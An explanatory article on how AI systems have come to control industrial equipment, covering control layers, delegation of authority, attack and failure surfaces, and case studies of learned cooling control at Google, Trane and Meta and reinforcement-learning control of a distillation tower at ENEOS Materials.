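# Autonomous AI control of industrial systems: how it has grown, and the failures and attacks it makes possible

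## How industrial plants are controlled and what it means to delegate control

Industrial control keeps physical equipment such as boilers, pumps, conveyors and cooling systems within the conditions its owners want. The hardware and software that monitor or change this equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. Power stations, water works, refineries, factories and large buildings depend on OT.

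Process control emerged as a discipline around 1920, when large continuous plants such as refineries and ammonia works appeared. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) recounts that these plants at first had one operator for each valve, but that this soon became impractical and automatic controllers took over. People or fixed rules still made many decisions, such as what level to hold, when to start a second pump and whether to shut down. Plant owners have begun to hand some of those decisions to AI systems. How much that matters depends on where in the control system the AI sits and what it may change there, so this section describes the control system first.

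### One tank and its layers of control

An industrial plant might have a tank four metres high. Liquid enters through a valve, a coil near the bottom heats it, and a pump sends it to the next part of the plant. The level should stay at about two metres. If it falls too low, the coil runs dry, and if it rises too high, hot liquid spills over the rim.

The lowest layer consists of the level sensor, the valve and the pump. The sensor turns the height of the liquid into an electrical signal. The valve and the pump are actuators, parts that do something physical in response to a command.

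The next component is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads the sensors, runs a fixed program and commands the actuators in a short, repeating cycle. It compares the measured level with the setpoint, or target value, of two metres and opens or closes the valve accordingly. The same program can hold an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action. On this tank, the interlock keeps the coil off whenever the level is below half a metre.

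One PLC can control a single tank, but a refinery has many control loops, and a basic process control system connects them. In large plants this is usually a distributed control system (DCS). According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, a supervisory controller in a DCS sends setpoints to local controllers around the site and collects their readings.

The human operator sits above that, watching the plant on screens and changing setpoints, and can switch a loop to manual and position the valve personally. If the level passes 3.8 metres, an alarm sounds and the operator has to work out why and respond. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. It allows a figure of one in a hundred only where a plant has taken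 exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

The last layer is the safety instrumented system, whose only purpose is to bring the plant to a safe state when the process passes a limit. Here it would be a separate switch at 3.9 metres, with its own logic and its own shut-off valve on the inlet. When the liquid reaches the switch, the valve closes, a protective shutdown that engineers call a trip. The safety system is separate because a fault in ordinary control should not be able to disable the protection against that fault. NIST notes that plants used to keep the control and safety systems physically apart, but that some modern designs let them communicate or combine them in one device.

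### How the controller decides

The level controller most likely uses a rule called PID (proportional, integral and derivative), which doesn't require a model of the tank. The proportional part opens the valve further when the current gap between the level and the setpoint is larger. On its own, it leaves the level slightly off target, because it needs some gap to hold the valve at a new position. The integral part adds up past gaps and keeps adjusting the valve until the offset is gone. The derivative part responds to how fast the gap is changing.

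Model-predictive control uses a model of the process to predict how it will behave over the coming minutes or hours, then computes the moves that best meet a stated objective, such as low energy use within temperature limits. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) points out that control gets worse when the model represents the process poorly.

Large plants combine these methods in layers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a scheme in which an optimiser picks economically attractive setpoints every few hours or days, a model-predictive controller works out how to reach them, and PID loops carry out the result within seconds. Machine learning can replace the optimiser or the model-predictive controller while the PID loops stay unchanged. The phrase "AI runs the plant" is therefore vague, since an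 AI system that replaces the optimiser may adjust the process a few times a day, through two layers of conventional control.

Newer control methods have only partly replaced older ones. Model-predictive control became common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s, but Skogestad finds that it spread to other process industries much more slowly than people expected. Simple loops are often good enough. A controller that handles many variables together may always perform better in theory, but someone has to build its model and keep it accurate.

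### Setpoints, valves and logic

There are three quite different ways for software to "control" the tank.

AI software can choose the setpoint. For example, it changes the value from 2.0 metres to 2.3, and the PID loop brings the process to the new level. The loop still corrects for disturbances, and the PLC can reject any value outside a permitted range. The effects of a poor setpoint usually appear slowly.

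The software can move the valve directly. It then takes over the control loop's work and has to keep up with the process second by second. If it stalls for a minute, the valve stays where it was while the level keeps changing. The interlock on the coil and the high-level trip still apply.

The software can also rewrite the control logic, which includes the PLC program, the alarm limits, and the permitted range for the setpoint. Such a change may have no visible effect for months. For example, if someone deletes the coil interlock in March, they may not discover the problem until the level drops in October. Disconnecting the software does not undo the edit, which may have removed a rule that would have contained a later mistake.

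### Scope of control

"Scope of control" means what a system is allowed to do, as distinct from how intelligent it is. Five things determine this scope: what the system may change, the limits on those changes, how often it may make them, whose approval it needs, and how many sites it controls.

For the tank, a narrow delegation might let the AI system change only the level setpoint, between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, at most once every ten minutes, without approval inside that range, and on this one tank. Loosening any of these terms changes the risk, even if the software stays the same. A flaw in a model used at one site is a local nuisance, but if forty sites use the same model, the flaw can cause trouble at all of them at once, and the effects could be worse if they all draw on the same power grid. A PLC can enforce the range whatever number it receives, whereas a range written into the AI system's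 own instructions holds only as long as that system works properly.

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that an AI's authority creates risk and that its capability alone does not. He also asks under what conditions the AI may make a change, and how short the path is from its decision to a physical consequence. His claim is a little too strong, since a weak system with wide authority is surely worse than a competent one with the same authority. But it directs attention to authority, which is the part a plant owner can set.

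Authority tends to grow in steps.

| Step | On the tank | What can still stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The screen suggests 2.3 metres | The operator, who has to enter the number |
| Action after approval | The operator presses "accept" and the software writes 2.3 | The operator, if he or she really checks |
| Closed-loop control | The software writes a new setpoint every ten minutes | Limits in the PLC, alarms, the trip |
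| Choosing among kinds of action | The software may change the setpoint, start a spare pump, close the inlet or call a technician | The same, provided that each kind of action has its own limits |
| Changing software and settings | The software edits the PLC program or the alarm limits | Only what the edits cannot reach, such as a separate safety system |

Control engineers use "closed loop" for any control that uses feedback, including a PID loop from the 1930s. In discussions of AI, the term usually means that the system's outputs reach the equipment without a person entering or approving them.

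*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such autonomy scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea remote operation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) instead ranks industrial agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools) by capability, from helping a human operator to coordinating several processes and, at the highest level, improving themselves.

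A plant could buy an agent near the top of that capability ranking and let it only give advice. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), working at ExxonMobil, base their scheme on this distinction and score what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate scales. In the middle of the permission scale, an agent may act only if a human approves, the action can be reversed, or a safeguard is ready to limit the harm. They give a change to source code in a repository as an example of a reversible action and a command to a chemical process as an example of an irreversible one. In the case of the tank, restoring the old setpoint does not return hot liquid to it.

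Zheng and colleagues also observe that a less capable system may warrant more freedom if its scope is narrow. The PID loop is the extreme case. It has no understanding of the process it controls, yet it adjusts a valve all day without approval. The steps in the table therefore do not rank danger by themselves. Setpoint changes made without approval within a ten-centimetre range may be far safer than a single approved change across the whole tank, especially if the person approving it has accepted two hundred requests that week and may no longer be checking them carefully.

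Most industrial AI is still on the lower steps. Koelemij writes that it typically advises, and TechTarget, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that industrial agents mostly coordinate work around the machinery, for instance by routing repair jobs. Joint guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC (the US and Australian cyber-security agencies) and seven partner agencies similarly says that predictive models typically work close to the equipment and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the business systems above it.

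### Attack surface and failure surface

Every step up the table increases the system's attack surface. The term comes from software security, where Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced it informally for Windows. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) formally defines it as the ways in which an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. The model covers three kinds of resource: methods (functions that something outside can call), channels (connections such as network sockets) and data items (such as files the system reads or writes). A resource adds more to the attack surface if an attacker could do much damage through it, and less if using it takes much effort.

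The result is a relative measure, which Manadhata and Wing use only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one operating system. A large attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and to greater effect, but they stress that it does not mean the code contains many flaws.

Software that gains the right to write the tank's setpoints adds a method (the write function) and a channel (the link from its server to the control system) that an attacker could use. It already had its data items, perhaps a demand forecast and a history of sensor readings, when it only gave advice. They are now more valuable to an attacker, because a false forecast can change the tank's level without anyone breaking into the PLC.

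By analogy with the attack surface, a system's failure surface is all the ways it can reach an unacceptable state with no adversary involved. It is not a standard measure, and there is no agreed method for counting it. An analyst can list the points where an attacker could enter a system, but a failure doesn't need an entry point, so the same method doesn't work. The nearest established practice is that of process engineers, who list hazardous scenarios and estimate how often each might occur. The term is still useful as a reminder that the same permission adds to both surfaces, while better passwords reduce only the attack surface.

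### What one write permission does to the tank

Suppose the level sensor has slowly drifted and now reads half a metre low. Operators have kept the setpoint at two metres for years, so the true level in the four-metre-high tank is 2.5 metres, and nobody has noticed.

The plant also has software that recommends tank levels based on demand forecasts. The owner later lets the software write the setpoint itself, up to 3.6 metres, which seems safe because the alarm is set at 3.8. When the forecast shows a shortage ahead, the software sets the level to 3.6. That command is correct given the sensor reading, and the PID loop correctly fills the tank towards a reading of 3.6. But the sensor reads low, and at that reading the true level would be 4.1 metres, ten centimetres above the rim. The alarm uses the same sensor, so it stays silent. Only the separate switch at 3.9 metres prevents a spill.

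No component broke that day, and an operator who entered a setpoint of 3.6 would have got the same result. But operators rarely changed the setpoint, and the unused space at the top of the tank had been compensating for the faulty sensor. Optimisation tends to use up such slack because it seems unnecessary if the inputs are assumed to be correct.

The same permission can cause other problems. The software may act on readings that are ten minutes old and lower the level just as the coil comes on. It may write a new setpoint while the loop is in manual for maintenance, which has no effect until a technician switches back to automatic and the valve swings open. It may also raise a setpoint that an operator lowered for a good reason. Koelemij groups problems like these under "control integrity", noting that authentic data can still be too old or wrong for the current operating mode. CISA and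 ASD's ACSC add that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, so a permission that was reasonable at the start may not remain reasonable.

Fixed automation also fails, sometimes in this way. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, where the control system used no AI. According to the *Buncefield* report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, the tank's gauge had been sticking on and off since August. At 03:05 it stuck again while petrol kept flowing in. Three alarms depended on the gauge, and none sounded. An independent high-level switch should have closed the inlet, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractor had left the padlock off, believing it was an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to spill at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped,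 the vapour exploded shortly after six, and more than 40 people were injured.

Mundane failures are far more common. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) cites an estimate that only a quarter of PID loops in a typical plant improve the process, while 30 per cent run in manual and another 30 per cent make the process more variable. *Process Safety Beacon*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a tank farm where a review team found the high-high alarms on several tanks set at 99 per cent of the tank's height, too high for anyone to react in time.

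AI control should therefore be judged by comparing the failures that a particular delegation adds with those it removes, rather than against a faultless plant. Delegation does remove some failures. NIST observes that people may be unable to meet the timing needs of a process reliably, which is why automatic controllers exist. Software that writes setpoints does not mistype them as a tired operator might, and it can continuously check every reading against all the others. At Buncefield, the gauge showed a constant level for two and a half hours while the tank was filling. A fixed rule of a few lines could have flagged that contradiction, so the incident is not much of an argument for AI in particular. The better case for machine learning is in detecting faults for which nobody thought to write a rule, such as a failing pump whose early signs are spread faintly across a dozen sensors.

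However, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If the tank's setpoints have been automatic for two years, an operator who has to take over in an emergency may never have run it by hand.

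## Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres are probably the best-known case of a company moving a learned system from advice to closed-loop control of physical equipment, in this case the equipment that removes heat. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In many data centres, chillers (large refrigeration machines) produce cold water, pumps carry it to the server rooms, and fans there blow air across coils filled with the water. Cooling towers outside release the heat, mostly by evaporating water.

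The settings of these machines affect one another. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it gives the chillers colder water to push heat into, so they use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the server load and the number of machines running. Engineers usually choose the settings with fixed rules, but no set of rules works well for every combination of these conditions.

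### Advice in 2016

Google began applying machine learning to data centre cooling around 2014, and researchers from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, joined later. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.12 means that for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, another 0.12 goes to cooling, electrical losses and everything else. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the team could rule out recommendations that would take the site past its operating limits.

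The team tested the system at one live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. PUE fell when they were on and rose again when they were off. Evans and Gao report that cooling used 40 per cent less energy, which cut the PUE overhead (the part above 1.0) by 15 per cent. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, that cut would lower PUE to about 1.10 and save less than 2 per cent of the site's electricity. Switching back and forth at one site makes for a fair comparison, since the equipment stays the same and the weather changes little. But the published graph covers a single "typical day", and the post describes the saving as "up to" 40 per cent in one place and a consistent 40 per cent in another.

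People still made every change to the cooling. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) notes that data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation.

### Direct control in 2018

Operators were partly behind the push to remove that step. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore let the software control cooling directly at several data centres.

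Every five minutes, the data centre sends a snapshot of its sensor readings to software in Google's cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software discards any combination that it predicts would break a safety constraint or whose effects it cannot predict confidently. It then sends the data centre the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checks these instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

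The system adjusts chiller staging, pump speeds and airflow, among other things, according to *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres and surveys their operators. That scope is fairly wide, and the system acts 288 times a day without approval. But Google limited it to a smaller operating range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some savings, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

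Gamble and Gao report an improvement of 12 per cent at launch and around 30 per cent nine months later. These figures measure electricity used per unit of cooling delivered, averaged over the previous twelve months, against the sites' performance before AI control, so they are not comparable with the 40 per cent from 2016. Comparing with past performance gives weaker evidence than switching a system on and off, because other things at the sites may have changed too. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million, but software fixes could produce a similar increase.

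### Eight safeguards

Google listed eight safeguards in a post but described some of them in only a phrase, so the failures in this table are partly inferred from how such measures normally work.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Actions unlike those in the training data | Confident mistakes, for instance after training on a faulty sensor |
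| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | A software fault or a bad instruction from the cloud | A limit that is missing from both lists |
| Continuous monitoring | An approved action that turns out to break a constraint | Harm that no constraint describes |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A violation that would otherwise continue until someone reacted | Violations that a faulty sensor hides |
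| Smooth transfer during failover | Sudden jumps in equipment settings | A slow handover when the plant needs a fast one |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection | Instructions that arrive on time but rest on wrong readings |
| Local rules as backup | A plant left without a controller | Rules that no longer suit the plant after equipment changes |
| Human override | Anything an operator notices in time | Slow or subtle problems that nobody notices |

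The networks, both verification layers and the monitoring depend on the same sensors. One faulty temperature sensor could therefore give them all a wrong reading at once, much as one stuck gauge kept three alarms from sounding at Buncefield.

The fallback to local control is probably the most valuable safeguard on the list. The plant had run on the local control rules for years, so losing the AI mainly reduces efficiency. Overcooling is also a fairly safe way to fail because it mostly wastes electricity, whereas a chemical reactor often has no setting that is safe in every situation.

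### A trial in two commercial buildings

The 2018 post gives few details of the algorithm. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), by researchers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, gives much more detail about a method it describes as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error against a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trial as reinforcement learning but not the data-centre system, because no public primary source shows that Google used reinforcement learning there rather than ordinary predictive control.

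The trial covered two chiller plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days for about three months. The researchers left out the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Under the AI, the university's plant used about 9 per cent less energy than under Trane's rules, and the mixed-use building's plant used about 13 per cent less.

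This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. But the trials ran between seasons, and savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, so they might be smaller over a full year with a hot summer. Savings also grew during the trial, which Luo and colleagues suggest may be due to more data, software fixes and autumn weather.

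The software considered up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings every five minutes. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, as well as the highest or lowest value that each monitored quantity would reach over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights, so the spread between their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit, a combination stayed in the running only if

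μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ the spread and u the limit. With a water-temperature limit of 45°F (about 7°C), a prediction of 44.6 with a spread of 0.3 passes, while the same prediction with a spread of 0.6 fails. The software then usually chose the surviving combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In about one decision in twenty it did the reverse and favoured promising combinations whose effects were uncertain, in order to learn from them. That comes to some 14 small experiments a day on an occupied building, though they had to pass the same filter.

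Writing down the constraints turned out to be hard. The system had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but had never had to list them all in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that even operation under the ordinary rules violated them.

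Sensors got stuck, jumped or gave physically impossible values, and some reported in different units from the limits set for their readings. Sensors also drifted, so recalibrating one suddenly shifted its readings away from the data the software had learned from.

Data were also scarce. Each site produced around 300 samples a day, and the historical records came from operation under fixed rules, which had repeatedly produced the same settings. A network could therefore predict energy use quite accurately from weather and load without using the settings, which made it useless for choosing between them. The team caught this with tests that changed one setting and compared the predicted effect with what engineers knew to be true. They eventually trained only on data from AI-controlled operation, although they had about ten times as much from rule-based operation.

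Control returned automatically to Trane's rules if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Staff on either side could also switch the AI off. Only a person could switch it on again. Because the two controllers alternated daily, the fallback got a full test every other day. A plant that runs under AI control for a year doesn't get these regular tests unless its owner schedules them.

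### When the objective leaves something out

The reward in the Trane trial was the negative of the plant's energy use, so everything else that mattered had to be imposed as a constraint.

A chiller uses less energy when it makes warmer water, and the software could set each chiller anywhere from 40 to 52°F. The supply water could be no warmer than 45°F, and Luo and colleagues saw the software raise the temperature to that limit in some situations. Without the limit, raising the temperature further towards 52°F would have kept improving the reward, even as the coils in the building removed less heat and moisture and the rooms grew warm and damp.

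*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared control methods on a small test installation with 22 servers. Two of the competing learned methods saved more energy than others but let the air in front of the servers exceed its 22°C limit.

Equipment wear is harder to spot. In Luo and colleagues' data, one chiller used less energy than two at a cooling load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), but two used less than one at 800 tons, so the more efficient choice changes somewhere between those loads. If the load hovers around that point, an optimiser that counts only energy may start the second chiller at 14:00, stop it at 14:05 and start it again at 14:10, because each switch is predicted to save a little energy. Frequent starts wear motors and compressors, but the repairs come months later, so a 15-minute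 energy forecast doesn't include their cost.

In the trial, a chiller could not be switched on and off more than once every two hours. This made it harder to decide when to stop one, because the software had to predict whether the remaining chillers could cope for the next two hours. The team moved that decision from the learned model to hand-written rules.

None of Google's eight safeguards would reliably catch the rapid switching if nobody had thought of the two-hour rule. The networks may predict the energy saving with little uncertainty, neither verification layer would have a limit to apply, and the monitoring would detect no violation. An operator would have to notice how often the chiller was starting.

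PUE can also improve while a site's total power consumption rises, because server fans count as computing equipment. In an invented example, a site uses 1,000 kilowatts for computing and 120 for everything else, giving a PUE of 1.12. The optimiser lets the servers run warmer, which saves 10 kilowatts of cooling, but their fans speed up and use 20 more. Total consumption rises from 1,120 to 1,130 kilowatts, yet PUE improves to about 1.11. Nothing suggests that Google's system did this, but Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that PUE misses trade-offs involving temperature setpoints, water use and the efficiency of the computing equipment.

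Engineers can add a missing requirement as a hard constraint or as a penalty in the reward, but only if someone has thought of it first. Zhan and colleagues chose penalties that grow as temperatures approach and pass their thresholds. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get facility managers to quantify such penalties, so they filtered out forbidden actions instead.

Even a correct constraint can fail if its sensor is inaccurate. In one case Luo and colleagues describe, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The software learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the supply sensor read exactly 45°F. They present this as a useful correction, which it is if the supply sensor was accurate. But if the supply sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2°F over the limit even though every check passed.

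### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a similar pilot that began in 2021, in which a learned model directly set how much air the fans supplied. Meta trained the model in a physics-based simulator because learning on a live site could overheat the servers. Fan energy fell by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and temperatures stayed within specification. According to *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), Meta has extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. The savings figures still come from the pilot, and most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling.

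Zhan and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, trained their controller on 15 to 20 months of logs from a commercial data centre in China, without a simulator or live experiments. The operator first let it control 4 of the cooling units in each of two server rooms, then 6, then all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, they observed no temperature violations, and the ratio of cooling-unit energy to server energy was 14 to 21 per cent lower than under PID control. The largest reductions come from a weak comparison, between autumn days and days in May. The figures also exclude the chillers, and the cooling units used only 4 to 6 per cent as much energy as the servers to begin with, so the saving is around 1 per cent of server energy.

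Percentages like these refer to different things, such as fans, cooling units or a whole chiller plant. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect. Google's 2016 result remains the industry's best-known benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

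Talib says that Google and Meta already use learned control in live operation, that Microsoft is piloting it, and that it does not involve large language models. She also warns that it can cause new failures, including unstable control after a sensor fault, settings that swing back and forth because of poor tuning, and operators who lose track of why the plant is doing what it does. She thinks every owner has to decide whether the plant should be able to run safely, if less efficiently, without the AI.

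Most operators remain reluctant to let AI control cooling. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, conducted in April and May 2026, 31 per cent would let a suitably trained AI system choose values such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent a year earlier. 71 per cent would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, and 16 per cent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. The question did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports about consumer chatbots influenced the answers.

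*Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) lists loss of control, opaque decisions and unclear accountability among operators' usual objections. Smolaks considers the efficiency gains from AI cooling control proven, and expects operators to favour advisory tools in the short term because these can build confidence. Vigilent, a vendor that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, told him that its product had never caused an outage and that its fail-safes switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem.

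Independent confirmation of such claims is scarce. Donnellan and colleagues write that the few organisations with experience of specialised AI in data centres are reluctant to share their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage. The same secrecy would also hide failures, so the clean records that Meta, Vigilent, and Zhan and colleagues report may not be typical.

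## Reinforcement learning in chemical and gas plants

Chemical plants have less room for error than data centres. Many hold flammable or toxic material, and some of their processes have no automatic rules to fall back on if a learned controller fails. At least two plants nonetheless use reinforcement learning to control part of a process directly. A plant in Japan uses it to set two valves on a distillation tower, and one in Saudi Arabia runs several learned controllers side by side in a gas-treatment unit.

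Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, supplied the software for both. The performance figures come from Yokogawa and its customers, who all have an interest in good results, and the trade press mostly repeats them.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The tower stands in Yokkaichi, at a plant that belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. It purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates substances by boiling point. Heat drives the more volatile ones up the tower as vapour, while the rest run down as liquid and collect at the bottom. Butadiene is difficult to separate this way because it boils at nearly the same temperature as some of the substances mixed with it.

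The tower gets part of its heat from boiler steam and the rest from waste heat from other processes. Waste heat is cheaper, but its supply varies, as a Yokogawa vice president explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Rain and sudden cold also disturb the tower. Operators had to use as much waste heat as they could while keeping the liquid level steady, because swings in the level harm the product.

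PID loops and more advanced controllers already ran much of the plant, but neither could handle these two valves. So operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. (Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.) Sakura said his team picked the tower for this reason and did not want to replace controllers that already worked well.

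The AI would therefore take over from people and set the valve positions directly, with no PID loop underneath to correct a poor choice. It would have a lot of authority, but only over a very small part of the plant. The process is also fairly slow, and if people could manage it with an adjustment every 15 minutes, they would probably have time to notice a bad one.

### How the algorithm learns

The software uses the factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP) algorithm, which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Yokogawa's announcements do not specify the reward used at Yokkaichi, but papers from the same group describe closely related algorithms in some detail.

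Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tested its predecessor, KDPP, on three water tanks placed one above another. A valve feeds the top tank, and the water runs down through the middle tank into the lowest one, which the controller must keep 30 per cent full. This is awkward to do by hand because a change at the valve takes a while to reach the lowest tank.

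Every two seconds, the software received the three levels, two flow rates and the valve position. It then chose one of five moves: close the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3. The reward for each step was

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level of the lowest tank in per cent. A level of exactly 30 earns 3 points, a level of 20 or 40 earns 2, and an empty tank earns nothing.

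Choosing the move with the best immediate reward would work badly, given the delay. Reinforcement learning instead estimates the total reward that can follow from each state of the tanks:

V\*(s) = max over π of Σ π(a|s) · τ(s′|s,a) · [r + γV\*(s′)]

Here V\*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s, and the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. The policy π gives the probability of choosing each action, τ is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and r is the reward for that step. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the experiment, the software opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the level reached 30 per cent. If it had waited until the level was right, the water already on its way down would have raised the level past the target.

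Ordinary reinforcement learning can need far more trials than is practical on real equipment. KDPP reduces the number in two ways. It limits how much each update changes the policy, so a few misleading samples cannot undo what it has already learned. It also estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from the values of similar ones, using kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two states are.

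After 30 trials, which took about four hours, the software brought the level into the permitted band in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID controller. It did so only with four sets of readings per step, and with one set it never settled. The PID controller was more accurate once it had settled, averaging 29.96 per cent against the software's 31.36. Takami and colleagues had tuned the PID controller with a 1942 method that tends to cause overshoot, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed.

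The "factorial" part of FKDPP deals with plants that have many valves. With five possible moves per valve, two valves allow 25 combinations and ten valves allow almost ten million. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) split up the set of actions so that the software did not have to search every combination. If it could consider each valve separately, ten valves would leave only 50 moves to evaluate, but it could probably miss moves that work well only in combination. Their version learned to run a simulated chemical plant about as well as a leading model-based controller, but they did not try it on a real plant.

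Model-predictive control solves a new optimisation problem at each step, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its computing in advance. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) counts this as an advantage because the trained policy needs little computing power while it runs. However, a model-predictive controller usually has the plant's limits written into each calculation. A trained policy may only have learned to avoid exceeding them, so someone has to enforce them outside the policy.

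### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the algorithm on it (Yokogawa, 2022). Training took about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing. The team then checked the controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. If engineers could not explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

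As in the Trane cooling trial, the old records covered only settings the plant had already used. Comparing a command with them could show that it was unusual, but not what effects it would have.

The next phase partly filled that gap. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's distributed control system. The real tower now responded to the AI's choices, but only to those an operator found reasonable. Operators were probably most likely to reject any unusual moves, so the team would have learned least about the effects of those moves, which it also understood least to begin with.

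Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) includes the project at this stage in a set of worked examples on AI in plants. The AI's output had to stay within the equipment's safe operating range, and the interlocks and alarms were independent of the AI. In another example, from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the AI also has to signal when the plant enters conditions outside its training. The butadiene example lists no such signal. Such a signal would be useful on any learned controller, because a policy produces a valve position for every reading, even one unlike any in its training.

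Closed-loop control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The goal had been at least 30 days, and the run ended because the plant was due for maintenance. At their previous rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials report that operators never took over manually and that no product fell outside its specification.

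Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. There was no manual takeover partly because people decided to leave the AI on. They turned out to be right, but an operator who sees the AI do something unfamiliar cannot easily tell whether it is a clever adjustment or the start of a failure.

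After the maintenance shutdown, the AI ran the tower for about another year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Sakura said in 2026 that it had been in routine use for more than four years without any problem related to the model. The AI keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, and the staff hope to reduce that to 2 per cent.

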